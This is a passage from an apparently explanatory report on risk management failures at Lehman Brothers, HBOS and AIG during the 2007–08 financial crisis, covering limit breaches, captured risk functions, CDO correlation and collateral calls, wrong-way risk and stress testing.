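*Risk* magazine named Antoncic its bank risk manager of the year for her work in 2005. By late 2006 and early 2007, she recalled in Knowledge at Wharton's *The Good Reasons Why Lehman Failed*, "I was just sidelined." She has an obvious interest in saying so, but the examiner's evidence on the first limit increase, the single transaction limit and Archstone supports her.

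Her department also lacked independence. Valukas told Congress that it reported to the head of a business line in 2006 and 2007, although regulations required it to report directly to senior management. One executive, David Goldfarb, was in charge of both managing risk and investing the firm's own money. In March 2006 he had described Lehman as "pedal to the metal in growth mode".

In October 2007 Lehman moved Antoncic to a new post dealing with governments and financial officials and replaced her with Christopher O'Meara, the chief financial officer. *The Lehman Brothers Bankruptcy B* (Metrick, 2019) calls her replacement a deal maker without professional experience in risk management. The career described in RTTNews' *Lehman Shifts CFO Chris O'Meara to Head Global Risk Management* consists of finance jobs, so "deal maker" seems wrong, though the lack of risk management experience fits.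 Even so, according to a colleague's email from May 2007, O'Meara had "significant concerns" about the size of the property book.

Lehman had also removed Michael Gelband, the head of fixed income, in May 2007. Valukas found that this was partly because Gelband had not been aggressive enough about growth, though Fuld gave a different account. Gelband's successor, Roger Nagioff, wanted to shrink the leveraged loan business at once. But Kirk thought Gelband had lost his job partly because he opposed that business, and Nagioff believed he would get only one chance to persuade Fuld. He spoke to Fuld at the end of May and won approval for a reduction four weeks later. Lehman committed another $25.4 billion before the business slowed in August.

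### What the board and the SEC knew

The directors knew about the strategy and supported it. In January 2007 management told them about the large increase in the limit and the plan to invest more of the firm's own money, and they agreed that Lehman had to take more risk to compete.

The directors knew less about how the controls were working. In March 2007 a manager preparing a board presentation on subprime mortgages wrote that Gregory "doesn't want too much detail" and wanted an optimistic tone. In June the directors heard that usage had averaged $2.6 billion over the quarter, against a limit of $3.3 billion. The average was correct, but daily usage had by then almost reached the limit. Management did not tell them until 15 October that Lehman had been over the firm-wide limit for more than four months. It never told them that it had stopped applying the single transaction limit. The stress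 test exclusions first appeared in committee papers in January 2008, and none of the directors whom the examiner asked remembered noticing the mention.

Lehman told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervised it under a voluntary programme, in writing that the firm-wide limit was a binding constraint that "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". In July 2007 Lehman's risk staff were still telling SEC officials that VaR was only a "speed bump" and that risk appetite was the true limit. At the time, Lehman's figure for how much of that limit it had used left out Archstone.

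In October the SEC learned of the 20% excess and asked only whether Lehman had reported it to the right people internally. The SEC also knew that the stress tests omitted commercial property. Its officials told the examiner, Valukas, that they did not second-guess business decisions if senior managers knew about the breaches. Mary Schapiro, who later chaired the SEC, told Congress that the programme was "never adequately staffed" and "flawed in its design", as Courthouse News reported. Valukas thought it far from clear that even the most engaged regulator could have saved Lehman, but he presumed the bank would have taken less risk if someone had made it follow its own limits.

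### Reasons for growing

Fuld believed that other banks were earning high returns by investing their own money and that Lehman was missing out. He, Gregory and McGee also thought that each dollar earned on a leveraged loan would bring in five dollars of later business. When the subprime market weakened, management saw a chance to gain on competitors who were retreating, as Lehman had gained on them in earlier downturns. Like many government officials, management expected the trouble to stay within subprime mortgages.

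These arguments could justify growth in almost any conditions. Lehman grew in leveraged loans and property because its rivals were growing, but kept making mortgage loans because its rivals were pulling back. A Lehman risk analyst wrote in February 2007 that the rest of the industry was tightening credit while "we are moving in the opposite direction".

Other banks also felt pressure to keep up. In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, told the Financial Times that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that while it was playing "you've got to get up and dance". He was talking about lending for private equity buyouts, where Lehman was also expanding. One chief executive's remark is weak evidence about a whole industry, but changes in loan terms are further evidence of this pressure. According to estimates in Valukas, loans without the usual conditions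 protecting the lender rose from less than 1% of leveraged loans in 2004 to over 18% in 2007.

Competition cannot fully explain what Lehman did, because in the first half of 2007 Lehman was a more aggressive leveraged lender, relative to its equity, than any of its competitors.

### Why breaking the limits was not unlawful

The examiner found no "colorable" claims against Lehman's officers or directors over their risk decisions, meaning claims with enough credible evidence for a court to uphold them. Lehman was incorporated in Delaware, where the law protects business judgments unless they are grossly negligent. A claimant would therefore have had to show that the officers were reckless or irrational, but the officers had expected the deals to make money. The directors had even stronger protection because the law allowed them to rely on management's reports.

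The limits were meant to make managers consider whether an investment was worth its risk, and managers could lawfully exceed or change them. The examiner also concluded that the officers had no legal duty to give the board more detail about the breaches than they did.

He did find colorable claims against Fuld, three successive chief financial officers and the auditor Ernst & Young over "Repo 105", an accounting device that Lehman used to take about $50 billion of assets off its balance sheet temporarily at the end of a quarter. So Lehman's executives could lawfully borrow and invest far beyond the firm's own limits, but they faced possible liability for misleading the public about the resulting balance sheet.

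### Telling a justified increase from an excuse

Firms sometimes have good reasons to raise a limit. They may have raised more capital, or several years of smaller losses than expected may have shown that their estimates were too pessimistic. Either reason would justify a higher limit even if the business were using only half of the old one. If managers raise a limit because the business has reached it, the only thing that has changed is how much business they want to do.

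An outsider cannot distinguish these cases from board minutes that give only the old and new limits. They would need to know how much of the limit the firm was using when someone proposed the change, what evidence was offered, and whether that evidence existed before the firm wanted the extra room. The record should also include the risk department's recommendation and the limit that the old method would now give. The same kind of record would help outsiders judge an AI developer's changes to its safety policy. An outsider could also check whether a firm ever lowers its limits, since new evidence should sometimes show that a risk is worse than expected.

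Lehman's first increase is the easiest to defend. Management set it in advance as part of an annual plan, and the board knew about it and agreed with the strategy. But the chief risk officer had recommended a much smaller increase, and the change in method accounted for part of the difference. The second increase made room for a deal that Lehman had already signed. The third came after months of breaches. By then the crisis had spread from subprime mortgages to the markets for commercial property and corporate loans, which was new evidence for a lower limit.

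## HBOS: a risk function without authority

Lehman had an experienced chief risk officer, and its executives overruled her. HBOS, a British bank that needed emergency money from the Bank of England on 1 October 2008, appointed three people to the equivalent post in under three years. None of them was a risk specialist or could veto a decision. HBOS lost money in a simpler way than UBS did, by making loans that borrowers could not repay.

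Most of the evidence comes from two inquiries. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of MPs and peers, published "An accident waiting to happen" in April 2013. UK Parliament's *Failure of HBOS linked to "colossal failure of senior management and the Board"* (2013) gives its conclusions. *The failure of HBOS plc (HBOS)* (2015), by Britain's financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, is the longer account. The two regulators had replaced the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised HBOS, so they were partly judging their predecessor.

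### Growth targets and bad loans

Halifax, a large mortgage lender, merged with Bank of Scotland in 2001 to form HBOS. The new bank aimed for a return on equity of about 20% and a 15% to 20% share of each of its main markets. Its assets grew from £477 billion in 2004 to £690 billion in 2008. Loans to customers grew about twice as fast as deposits, so HBOS borrowed the difference from financial markets.

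When the British mortgage business weakened, HBOS looked to its Corporate and International divisions for more income. In 2007 Corporate's loans grew by 22% and International's by 38%. Corporate specialised in commercial property and in companies rated below investment grade, and it sometimes took shares in the businesses it lent to. By September 2008 its thirty largest exposures totalled £30.9 billion, about a fifth of its portfolio.

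The regulators' figures for the losses HBOS recognised from 2008 to 2011 are:

| Division | Loans and securities, end of 2008 | Losses, 2008 to 2011 | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | £258 billion | £6.6 billion | 3% |
| Corporate | £123 billion | £21.9 billion | 18% |
| International | £62 billion | £15.5 billion | 25% |
| Treasury | £79 billion | £6.9 billion | 9% |
| Whole group | £522 billion | £52.6 billion | 10% |

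The total includes £1.7 billion that the regulators could not assign to a division. The Commission had earlier put Corporate's losses at about £25 billion. Both figures involve some judgement, because Lloyds absorbed HBOS's divisions after the takeover.

At the end of 2007 HBOS had about £22 billion of shareholders' equity, or £1 for every £30 of assets. The Corporate division's losses alone were roughly as large as that equity, though the bank also had income to offset them.

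HBOS's former leaders blamed the closure of the funding markets for much of the damage. The closure explains why HBOS ran out of cash that autumn, but the Commission concluded that the losses would have made the bank insolvent anyway. It noted that Lloyds later repaid all the government-backed funding, but HBOS had also needed new equity from taxpayers. The recession made the losses worse, though Corporate lost a larger share of its loans than any other major British bank, and they all faced the same recession.

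### Who checked the loans

HBOS had three lines of defence, but it put each division's risk staff in the first line. They reported to the head of the division, and their pay depended on how the division performed. A central department, Group Risk, was supposed to challenge them. The accounting firm PwC reviewed this arrangement for the FSA in 2004 and thought it was generally working well, but warned that it depended on the central functions having "teeth".

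Jo Dawson, HBOS's first group risk director, told the Commission that the role carried influence but no authority. This was clearest in credit, where in practice the head of Corporate approved International's large loans and the head of International approved Corporate's. Group Risk reviewed a sample of loans after approval, and checked only whether the division had followed the process. Internal audit didn't assess credit decisions because it thought Group Risk or the business had the expertise. So each line of defence could assume that another was judging whether the loans were good.

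Nobody was adding up the risks across the group either. HBOS did not set a risk appetite for the whole group until November 2007. A group risk committee, set up to look at risks that the divisions shared, met only once, in January 2005. In May 2006 another committee asked for the group's total exposure to property, but several businesses could not provide the figures. The Corporate division had limits for each industry, but the bank, like Lehman, typically raised them when the division reached them.

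### Three risk directors in three years

HBOS created the post of group risk director in January 2005. It had hired a headhunter to look for outside candidates, but after the FSA accepted PwC's favourable report, it appointed Dawson, an internal candidate, because that was much cheaper. Her background was in sales, and she now oversaw a sales business she had previously run. After about a year she moved to a more senior job. Her successor, Dan Watkins, had no risk experience either, and left after 18 months to run the Retail division. Peter Hickman, who followed him, had little experience of credit risk.

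Meanwhile, HBOS's risk specialists left. Mike Ellis, the finance director who had been responsible for risk, retired in late 2004. Paul Moore, the head of group regulatory risk, left that December, and Angela Smith, the head of financial and operational risk, left in 2005.

At a meeting in March 2005, Smith had told the FSA that controls matched the risks everywhere except in the international businesses, which later lost the largest share of their loans. She also said that the shortage of risk resources was a conscious decision by the board. The supervisors noted that she had been a candidate for Dawson's job, which might explain her negative tone. They continued to question Group Risk's effectiveness but did not investigate further.

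### A board that rarely challenged

Twelve non-executive directors served on the HBOS board between 2005 and 2008. Only one had a background in banking, and he joined in May 2007. Meetings usually lasted two to three hours and had nine to sixteen agenda items. Risk was not a standing item. The investor relations team coordinated the monthly information pack, which gave more room to good news than to bad.

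Most of the directors the regulators interviewed said the chairman, Lord Stevenson, had encouraged debate. But Dawson said Stevenson tended to give his own view before inviting questions. The minutes mostly summarise the papers presented, so they don't show whether he encouraged debate.

The directors' response to the information they had is better evidence. Every month they received a list of loan facilities above £75 million, and it kept getting longer. Meanwhile, Peter Cummings, the head of Corporate, was telling them that his division had a low-risk strategy. In January 2008 he reported that its commercial property lending had grown "very modestly" compared with its rivals', although the division's loans had grown by 22% in the year just ended. The FCA and PRA found no sign that anyone asked him to explain.

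### The dismissal of Paul Moore

Moore had been a partner at the accountants KPMG. According to *Paul Moore's memo in full* (Moore, 2009), his job at HBOS was to oversee whether the bank's managers complied with FSA regulation. He was therefore a compliance officer and was not responsible for approving or reviewing corporate loans.

On 25 October 2004 Ellis told the FSA that Dawson would become group risk director and that Moore would report to her. Two weeks later HBOS told Moore that he was redundant. In December he took his case to the FSA. He alleged that HBOS had dismissed him for doing his job well and for raising concerns, that the chief executive, James Crosby, had ignored the bank's own personnel policies, and that Dawson was not a fit person for her new post. He also said that the Retail division's culture resisted challenge from his team.

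The FSA delayed Dawson's approval, and HBOS hired KPMG, its auditor and Moore's former firm, to investigate. KPMG interviewed 28 people over about 80 hours. In April 2005 it reported that Moore's poor relationships with important colleagues were a key factor in his removal. It said it had seen no evidence that he was removed for doing his job too well, and nothing to suggest that Dawson was unfit for the post.

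Years later, Moore asked in the Sunday Herald why KPMG, the bank's auditor, had investigated his allegations. The regulators agreed that KPMG was an inappropriate choice even by the standards of the time, though Moore told them he had not objected at the outset. They thought the investigation itself was thorough. Crosby had complained to KPMG that it interviewed too many people and was needlessly hostile, which suggests it was not as lenient as he might have wanted.

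The larger problem is that KPMG's explanation and Moore's could both be true. A compliance officer will probably get on badly with a sales division if he keeps telling it to slow down, or if he is simply hard to work with. KPMG gave weight to the strong criticism of Moore by executives and non-executive directors, but the executives he had challenged were not neutral witnesses.

The Herald reported that Crosby told the Commission HBOS had not removed Moore for raising challenges. According to the journalist Ian Fraser, Moore replied that the bank could not have made his role redundant because the regulator required it. That argument is weak, because a bank can give a required role to someone else, and HBOS sought approval for Dawson to take on the compliance part of Moore's. The plan of 25 October is harder for HBOS to explain, because it kept Moore on under Dawson. The reorganisation therefore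 did not in itself require him to leave.

Neither later inquiry settled why he lost his job. The regulators reviewed how the FSA had handled the complaint and found its reliance on KPMG's report reasonable. The Commission looked at the wider system and concluded that the weaknesses of group risk were "a matter of design, not accident", according to the UK Parliament page. It held Crosby responsible for that design, his successor Andy Hornby responsible for failing to fix it, and Stevenson most responsible of all. According to Littleton Chambers, the FSA punished only one board executive, Cummings, whom it fined £500,000 and banned from senior banking jobs in 2012.

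### What Moore did and did not warn about

When Moore's memo became public in February 2009, Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the FSA. *Risk* reported in *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower* that Moore now alleged HBOS had been "going too fast", with aggressive sales and lending that threatened financial stability. This made Moore look as if he had foreseen the collapse.

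The FSA's record from 2004 is narrower. Moore's complaint about resistance to challenge concerned Retail, and he said his relations with every other division were good. Retail later lost 3% of its loans, while Corporate and International produced 71% of the group's losses. HBOS would probably still have failed even if it had done everything Moore wanted in Retail.

His case is therefore weak evidence that HBOS silenced someone who had spotted the fatal loans, but it does suggest what other risk staff could expect if they fell out with a powerful division. Even if KPMG was right about the reason, those staff had seen a senior colleague lose his job after a difficult relationship with the sales executive who then became head of risk.

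### Four routes to capture

A risk function is captured when its staff come to serve the business they are supposed to check. This can happen through pay, promotion and dismissal, or reporting lines, or because risk staff share the business's belief in its strategy. HBOS had all four to some degree, but the evidence that they affected decisions is much stronger for some than for others.

HBOS tied the pay of divisional risk staff to the results of their divisions. This was a bad incentive, but it is unclear how much difference it made, and the FCA and PRA said only that it "could have" compromised the staff's objectivity. Retail had the same arrangement, so it can't by itself explain why Corporate did so much worse. But Retail also had better data and its mortgages were safer loans, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from pay. In late 2008 divisional risk staff joined Group Risk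 in raising serious concerns that Corporate was setting aside too little for bad loans. Their pay evidently wasn't keeping them silent by then, though the losses were also much harder to ignore.

The evidence on promotion is stronger. Crosby told the FSA that Dawson needed to succeed as risk director so that she could "use it as a launch pad for a more senior role". Watkins went straight from checking Retail to running it. Someone who expects to join the division heads within two years has a reason not to antagonise them.

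Still, neither inquiry identified a case of a risk director softening a finding to win promotion. Inexperience is another explanation for weak challenge, and it would have the same effect on someone who did not want promotion. Cutting the link between risk jobs and promotion is also not enough. PwC found in 2007 that HBOS's internal auditors rarely moved into senior business roles, and that this made it harder to attract and keep good people. Moore's dismissal is too disputed to show that HBOS punished people for challenging it.

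The record on reporting lines is fairly clear, at least below the top of the bank. Divisional risk staff answered to the people whose lending they assessed, and Group Risk could not overrule those people. Group Risk found weaknesses in the controls of the Australian business but could not get the business to fix them. In September 2005 the FSA told Dawson that a key test of her department was whether it could make the divisions stop doing things. This failure differs from capture because Group Risk was sometimes willing to object, but the divisions could ignore it.

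A more senior reporting line would not have been enough. The group risk director already reported to the chief executive, sat on the executive committee and regularly presented to the board. When risk staff argued for larger provisions in late 2008, they struggled to persuade senior managers, including the group risk director.

HBOS's leaders shared a belief that property lending was safe and that they were unusually good at it. In March 2008 Stevenson told the FSA's chairman that the bank was as safe as it could be. Five years later, former directors were still defending their record to the Commission, although by then they had reputations to protect.

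HBOS's Corporate division accepted that property prices could fall. In May 2007 an internal report described commercial property as overvalued, predicted a correction and noted that Corporate agreed. In September, as some rivals withdrew from property lending, Corporate saw a chance to win business from them. It seems to have believed that a downturn would hurt other lenders more.

Risk staff only partly shared this confidence, and Smith clearly did not share it. But Dawson recalled that until early 2008 almost every report to the board from Group Risk and internal audit described Corporate as steadily improving, with more to do. A veto would not have helped much if the people holding it believed those reports.

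John Mack, a former treasurer of Bank of America, was the only non-executive with a banking background. He told Stevenson and Hornby that he was worried about the bank's liquidity, regardless of what the rules required. The regulators found that the board began to question the executives' assurances about funding only after he arrived. By then HBOS had made many of the loans that would cause it to fail.

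## AIG and the banks it insured: losses that arrived together

UBS, Lehman and HBOS got into trouble mainly through their own decisions. But the losses of 2007 and 2008 hit many firms at once. Risk models had wrongly treated this as very unlikely, which made super-senior tranches look almost risk-free and the American insurer AIG look able to pay any claim on them.

### Why the average default rate is not enough

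In a hypothetical pool of 100 equal loans, each loan has a 5% chance of defaulting within a year, and lenders recover nothing after a default. Investors in the lower tranches absorb the first 12 defaults, so the senior tranche loses money only if there are 13 or more. If the loans default independently, the chance of that happening in a given year is about 0.15%, or less than once in 600 years.

Now suppose that one year in ten is bad. In a bad year 32% of the loans default, and in a good year only 2% do. The average default rate is still 5% (0.1 × 32% + 0.9 × 2%), but the chance of 13 or more defaults is now about 10%, because almost every bad year has that many. The senior tranche is nearly seventy times as likely to lose money as before, although each loan's chance of default hasn't changed. A lender may not be able to see the difference in past data. It has a 39% chance of seeing nine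 good years in a row, and its records would then show a default rate of about 2%.

In practice lenders recover part of a defaulted loan. If they recover half, it takes 24 defaults to cause a 12% loss, and the senior tranche loses money only from the 25th. The chance of at least 25 defaults is less than one in a billion if the loans are independent, but still above 9% if one year in ten is bad. The senior tranche's loss is modest, though. In an average bad year the pool loses 16%, the lower tranches absorb 12 points of that, and the senior tranche loses less than 5% of its value.

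The damage is much greater if a bank repeats the process. The middle tranche of this pool, which absorbs losses between 6% and 12%, is usually worthless after a bad year. A bank can collect the middle tranches of 40 such pools and divide them into tranches again to make a "CDO-squared". If the bad year hits all 40 pools together, it wipes out nearly all of the middle tranches, and the new senior tranche loses almost everything.

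Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, simulated a similar structure with a simplified version of the industry's standard model. When they doubled each bond's chance of default over five years from 5% to 10%, the expected payoff of the original senior tranches fell by only 0.01%. The middle tranche of the CDO-squared, which had started with a AAA rating, lost half of its expected payoff. They also assumed that bonds in different pools were unrelated, but mortgages in one country all depend on its house prices and economy, so the real result would probably be worse.

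CDOs made from mortgage-backed securities were effectively CDO-squareds, because many of those securities were already tranches of a mortgage pool. An index of BBB-rated subprime securities from early 2007 traded as high as 98.35 but had fallen to about 5 by August 2008.

Coval and colleagues also pointed out that a credit rating doesn't reflect when a loss is likely to occur. A senior CDO tranche can have the same rating as a catastrophe bond, which loses money after a hurricane or an earthquake. But the tranche loses money mainly in a deep recession, when its owner's other investments are falling too. Investors should therefore demand a higher return on the tranche than on the bond, but the returns offered were far too low.

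### How Moody's estimated correlation

To rate a CDO, an agency had to estimate how likely each security in it was to default and how likely the securities were to default together. According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, Moody's based the first estimate on its earlier ratings and did not look at the underlying mortgages. It had very little data for the second. Gary Witt, a former manager in its CDO unit, told the commission that Moody's had no good model of these correlations, so they "made them up". Moody's asked its analysts how related they thought the securities were.

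Moody's later introduced a model based on past trends, but its data came from years of rising house prices. The model implied that two mortgage securities were less closely correlated than two securities backed by credit card debt or car loans. After the losses, Moody's doubled or tripled its correlation assumption.

Moody's also had a commercial reason to prefer low correlation estimates. A lower estimate lets a bank turn more of a CDO into AAA tranches, which are easier to sell, and the banks chose which agencies to pay. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the agencies felt pressure to give favourable ratings. But the data from the boom would have misled even an agency without this conflict of interest, so it is hard to say how much of the error came from the fees.

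### What AIG insured

AIG was the world's largest insurance group, with more than $1 trillion of assets. Its subsidiary AIG Financial Products (AIGFP) sold credit default swaps. In exchange for regular payments, AIGFP promised to compensate the buyer of a swap if a particular debt went unpaid. AIG guaranteed AIGFP's obligations, so buyers could rely on the parent's credit rating, which was AAA until 2005.

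The most detailed official figures come from the Congressional Oversight Panel (2010), which reviewed the government's financial rescues. AIGFP's credit default swaps covered $527 billion of debt at their peak in 2007. Banks, mostly European, bought about $379 billion of this protection so they could hold less capital. A bank with $1 billion of loans might have needed $80 million of capital, but much less if AIGFP insured the safest $920 million.

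The swaps that ruined AIG covered the super-senior tranches of CDOs, many of them full of subprime mortgage securities. These swaps totaled about $72 billion in September 2008, roughly 3% of AIGFP's derivatives, but caused more than 90% of its losses on credit default swaps in 2007 and 2008. Those losses came from only 125 of its roughly 44,000 contracts.

Goldman Sachs bought the most protection of this kind, and Merrill Lynch and the French bank Société Générale also bought billions of dollars of it. Craig Broderick, Goldman's chief risk officer, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that AIG "looked like the perfect customer for this" because it had a high rating, great financial strength and apparent expertise.

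In December 2005, AIGFP decided to stop insuring new subprime CDOs because it thought lending standards had worsened. But it kept the swaps it had already sold and hedged very few of them. The managers of some insured CDOs could also replace old securities with new ones, and in 2006 and 2007 AIGFP continued to insure new CDOs that held no subprime mortgages. As a result, about a quarter of the portfolio included securities from those years, which were the worst.

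### A model that left out the collateral

AIGFP's former head, Cassano (2010), testified that the finance professor Gary Gorton used an actuarial model to set each deal's attachment point, the level of losses at which AIGFP would have to start paying. AIG's credit risk committee then had to approve the deal. In August 2007 Cassano told investors that it was hard to imagine a reasonable scenario in which AIG would lose even one dollar on these transactions.

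However, besides compensating buyers for defaults, AIGFP had agreed to hand over collateral (cash that the buyer holds as security) if the CDO's market value fell or the rating agencies downgraded AIG. The model did not cover this obligation. If a $1 billion tranche lost 30% of its market value, AIGFP could owe its customer up to $300 million in cash while every homeowner was still paying. Bond insurers, AIGFP's main competitors, paid only when actual losses occurred.

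AIGFP's first loss on the contracts that paid out only after a default was $15 million, in the last quarter of 2008. By then it had posted more than $30 billion of collateral. So the model may have been roughly right about defaults up to that point, although some of AIG's mortgage investments later lost principal. But it was the wrong model for deciding how much of this insurance AIG could afford to sell, because AIG could run out of cash long before defaults occurred.

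The committee's deal-by-deal approval had the same weakness as the approvals at UBS. A single swap was harmless to a company of AIG's size, but the danger lay in how much cash AIG could have to provide on all of its swaps at once.

### The collateral calls

The first collateral calls came in the summer of 2007. AIG argued that the market was temporarily illiquid and that the prices its customers were using were too low, and it could usually negotiate the amounts. This became harder as rating agencies downgraded CDOs and Citigroup and Merrill Lynch reported large losses on similar holdings. AIGFP lost $11.5 billion in 2007, about twice its total net income from 1994 to 2006, nearly all of it from a fall in the estimated value of its swaps.

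| Date | Collateral posted on the CDO swaps | AIG's rating from Standard & Poor's |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | About $7 billion | AA, with a warning of a possible cut |
| June 2008 | About $13 billion | AA−, after a cut in May |
| End of September 2008 | About $32 billion | A−, after a cut on 15 September |
| Early November 2008 | About $37 billion | After the rescue |

Falling CDO prices caused losses at AIG and led its customers to demand collateral. The losses also lowered AIG's credit rating, which entitled customers to still more collateral.

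AIG had also taken the same risk in its life insurance companies, which lent out securities in return for cash that the borrowers could reclaim at very short notice. Such cash normally goes into very safe, short-term investments, but from late 2005, just as AIGFP was withdrawing from subprime, AIG put much of it into mortgage securities. At its height in 2007, the securities lending programme held $76 billion, 60% of it in mortgage securities. When the collateral calls on AIGFP became known, the borrowers wanted their cash back too, and AIG couldn't sell the mortgage securities without large losses. The Congressional Oversight Panel concluded that AIG would have found it almost impossible to estimate how closely the two exposures would move together, because it did not fully understand the securities behind the swaps.

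### The rescue and the payments to banks

On 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman's bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve offered AIG a loan of up to $85 billion in return for a 79.9% stake. According to AIG (2009), $22.4 billion of the government's support went to AIGFP's customers as collateral by the end of the year. These payments did not stop the CDOs from losing value, so customers could keep calling for more collateral. AIGFP also tried to persuade its customers to cancel their contracts, but Engbith and Jeffereis describe these attempts as wholly unsuccessful.

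In November the Federal Reserve Bank of New York created a company called Maiden Lane III to buy the insured CDOs from the banks, which cancelled the swaps in return. The CDOs had a face value of $62.1 billion but were worth $29.6 billion, according to The Baseline Scenario's *The AIG-Maiden Lane III Controversy* (2009). The banks kept $35 billion of collateral and received about $27 billion from the sale, so they recovered the full face value. Mind Over Market's *Audit* (2009), a blog post that lists figures from a government audit, gives total payments of $16.5 billion to Société Générale, $14 billion to Goldman Sachs and $6.2 billion to Merrill Lynch.

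The Congressional Oversight Panel criticised the government for asking AIG's creditors to bear none of the loss. Goldman Sachs argued that accepting less than full payment would have caused it a loss, because it owed its own clients the full amount on the other side of these trades. AIG's failure could therefore have spread to Goldman's clients, who were relying on a hedge that depended on a company they had no contract with.

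### Why each hedge looked sound on its own

If a $1 billion tranche insured by AIG loses 40% of its value, AIG owes the bank holding it $400 million of collateral. That is a small sum for a company with over $100 billion of annual revenue, so the bank's risk staff could reasonably approve the hedge. But the same fall in prices entitles AIG's other customers to collateral too. A 40% fall across $72 billion of swaps would produce claims of $28.8 billion, close to what AIG had posted by the end of September 2008.

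This is wrong-way risk, the risk that a counterparty will owe more just as it becomes less able to pay. Suppose the tranche has a 2% chance of collapsing and AIG has a 1% chance of failing. If the two events are independent, there is a 0.02% chance that both happen. If AIG fails only when the tranche collapses, that chance rises to 1%. AIG's chance of failing is still 1%, but the bank is fifty times as likely to lose its insurance when it needs it. UBS had the same problem with the bond insurers that provided some of its hedges.

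A careful bank could reduce this risk. Goldman Sachs revalued its positions daily and demanded collateral as prices fell. When AIG did not provide enough, Goldman spent over $100 million on protection against an AIG default. Goldman has said these steps left it with "no material direct economic exposure to AIG".

That may be true of Goldman, but AIG's customers could not all have protected themselves this way. Any cash AIG paid to one was unavailable to the others. If AIG had gone bankrupt, many banks would have held uninsured CDOs at the same time, and those that tried to sell would have pushed prices down further. The firms that had sold Goldman protection against AIG's default would have faced large claims just after Lehman's collapse. Because of the rescue, nobody found out whether they could have paid.

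The European banks would have lost their capital relief at the same moment. Replacing AIG's protection on $379 billion of loans would have taken up to about $30 billion of new capital at the standard 8% capital requirement. AIG had paid these banks little collateral, but their exposure worried the Federal Reserve Bank of New York in the days before the rescue.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that supervisors recognised early on that CDOs and credit default swaps could concentrate risk, but assumed that Wall Street knew what it was doing. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Commission blamed the AIG bailout largely on the company's poor risk management and on the deregulation of derivatives. Peter Wallison, who dissented from the Commission's report, disputed that credit default swaps were a significant cause of the crisis, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2011). The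 losses did begin in mortgages, but the swaps made many banks depend on AIG's ability to pay, and AIG had not calculated how much cash they could all demand.

### How risk limits can make everyone sell

AIG's customers demanded collateral to protect themselves, which made AIG's failure more likely. In *Endogenous risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) define endogenous risk as risk from shocks that arise and grow inside the financial system. They argue that it does the greatest damage, and contrast it with exogenous risk, which comes from outside. Their examples include the 1987 stock market crash and the 1998 crisis at the hedge fund LTCM.

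*Nature of Financial Risk* illustrates the idea with London's Millennium Bridge, which swayed alarmingly when it opened in 2000. If a thousand people walk across a bridge independently, the chance that they will all fall into step is close to zero. But when the bridge moves, they all adjust their steps to keep their balance, which makes it sway more. An engineer who assumed they walked independently would make the same mistake as an analyst who assumed mortgages default independently.

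Value-at-risk limits can make banks sell the same assets at the same time, as VaR's critics warned in 2001. Suppose a bank holds a $1 billion portfolio with a daily volatility of 1% and is exactly at its VaR limit. If volatility doubles, VaR doubles too, and the bank has to sell half of the portfolio to get back under the limit. One bank's sale may hardly move prices, but fifty banks with the same assets and the same limit would have to sell $25 billion between them. If those sales move prices enough to raise measured volatility to 2.5%, each bank can hold only $400 million and must sell another $100 million. The market has become more dangerous because every risk manager followed the rules.

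If volatility instead falls to 0.5%, the same limit allows a portfolio of $2 billion. A bank that borrows to buy the extra assets has more debt for each dollar of its own capital, although its reported risk has not risen. It is then more vulnerable when volatility rises again.

*Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010) sets this out as a mathematical model in which traders act on the risk they perceive and their actions help determine the actual risk. *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, also by Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, describes the crisis of 2007 to 2009 as a "live laboratory" for such episodes. The model shows that this process can happen, but not how much of the selling in 2008 came from VaR limits rather than from collateral calls or lenders who wanted their money back. At AIG, the collateral terms and rating triggers were enough without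 VaR limits.

### Why the stress tests missed it

In principle, a stress test could have covered all this. In a February 2009 speech, *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, Andrew Haldane, the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, blamed the failure of such tests on short memories, connections between firms, and bad incentives.

The short memories came from what Haldane called the Golden Decade, from 1998 to 2007. British economic growth had been about four times as variable over the long run as it was in those years. Regulators asked banks to simulate a stress that comes once in 25 years. The worst annual fall in output in the 25 years before 2007 was 1.4%, but the average once-in-25-years fall since 1857 was 3.8%. Errors like this matter most for insurance against extreme events. He estimated that a firm using the Golden Decade's data would have underpriced insurance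 against a 50% fall in British share prices by nearly 90%.

The second problem was that a bank's risk depends on the condition of other banks. Haldane compared ordinary VaR figures for British banks, estimated from their share prices, with figures that assumed other institutions were under stress. The stressed figures were about 40% higher for the median bank and almost twice as high for some. A bank would have needed a map of the whole financial network to know the full consequences of Lehman's failure, and Haldane thought such a map was unrealistic even for the authorities.

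A bank's own test therefore could not properly account for how others would react. Suppose ten banks each plan to survive a crisis by selling $20 billion of bonds at a small discount. Each plan may be sensible on its own, but together they require somebody to buy $200 billion of bonds while every large bank is selling. AI developers may face a similar problem if they all rely on the same safeguards.

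Haldane proposed that the authorities set common scenarios and run the test in rounds. Banks would report their losses and what they planned to do about them, and the authorities would work out how those actions affected everyone else. The next round would start from the worse conditions that resulted.

Haldane's evidence on incentives was an anecdote from a meeting with banks before the crisis. Officials asked why the banks' stress tests were so mild. One banker replied that nobody had any reason to show management a severe one, because in a shock that large the staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. The other bankers looked at their shoes. One unnamed banker's remark is weak evidence, but Haldane also found that some banks needed months to run a new scenario, which suggests they weren't using the tests to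 make decisions.

Haldane wanted the authorities to write the scenarios partly because he thought officials "ought to be more immune to disaster myopia", the tendency to forget rare disasters. Earlier in the speech, though, he said that officials were just as likely to suffer from it, and that the tests they required had relied too heavily on the good years. Common scenarios make it easier to see how banks would affect one another, but if officials leave out a disaster that matters, every bank leaves it out too.

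## Why some banks lost less

Every large bank faced the same fall in mortgage prices, but some lost far more than others. UBS wrote down more than $40 billion, while a few of its competitors lost little in 2007. Comparing the two groups can help show which controls mattered.

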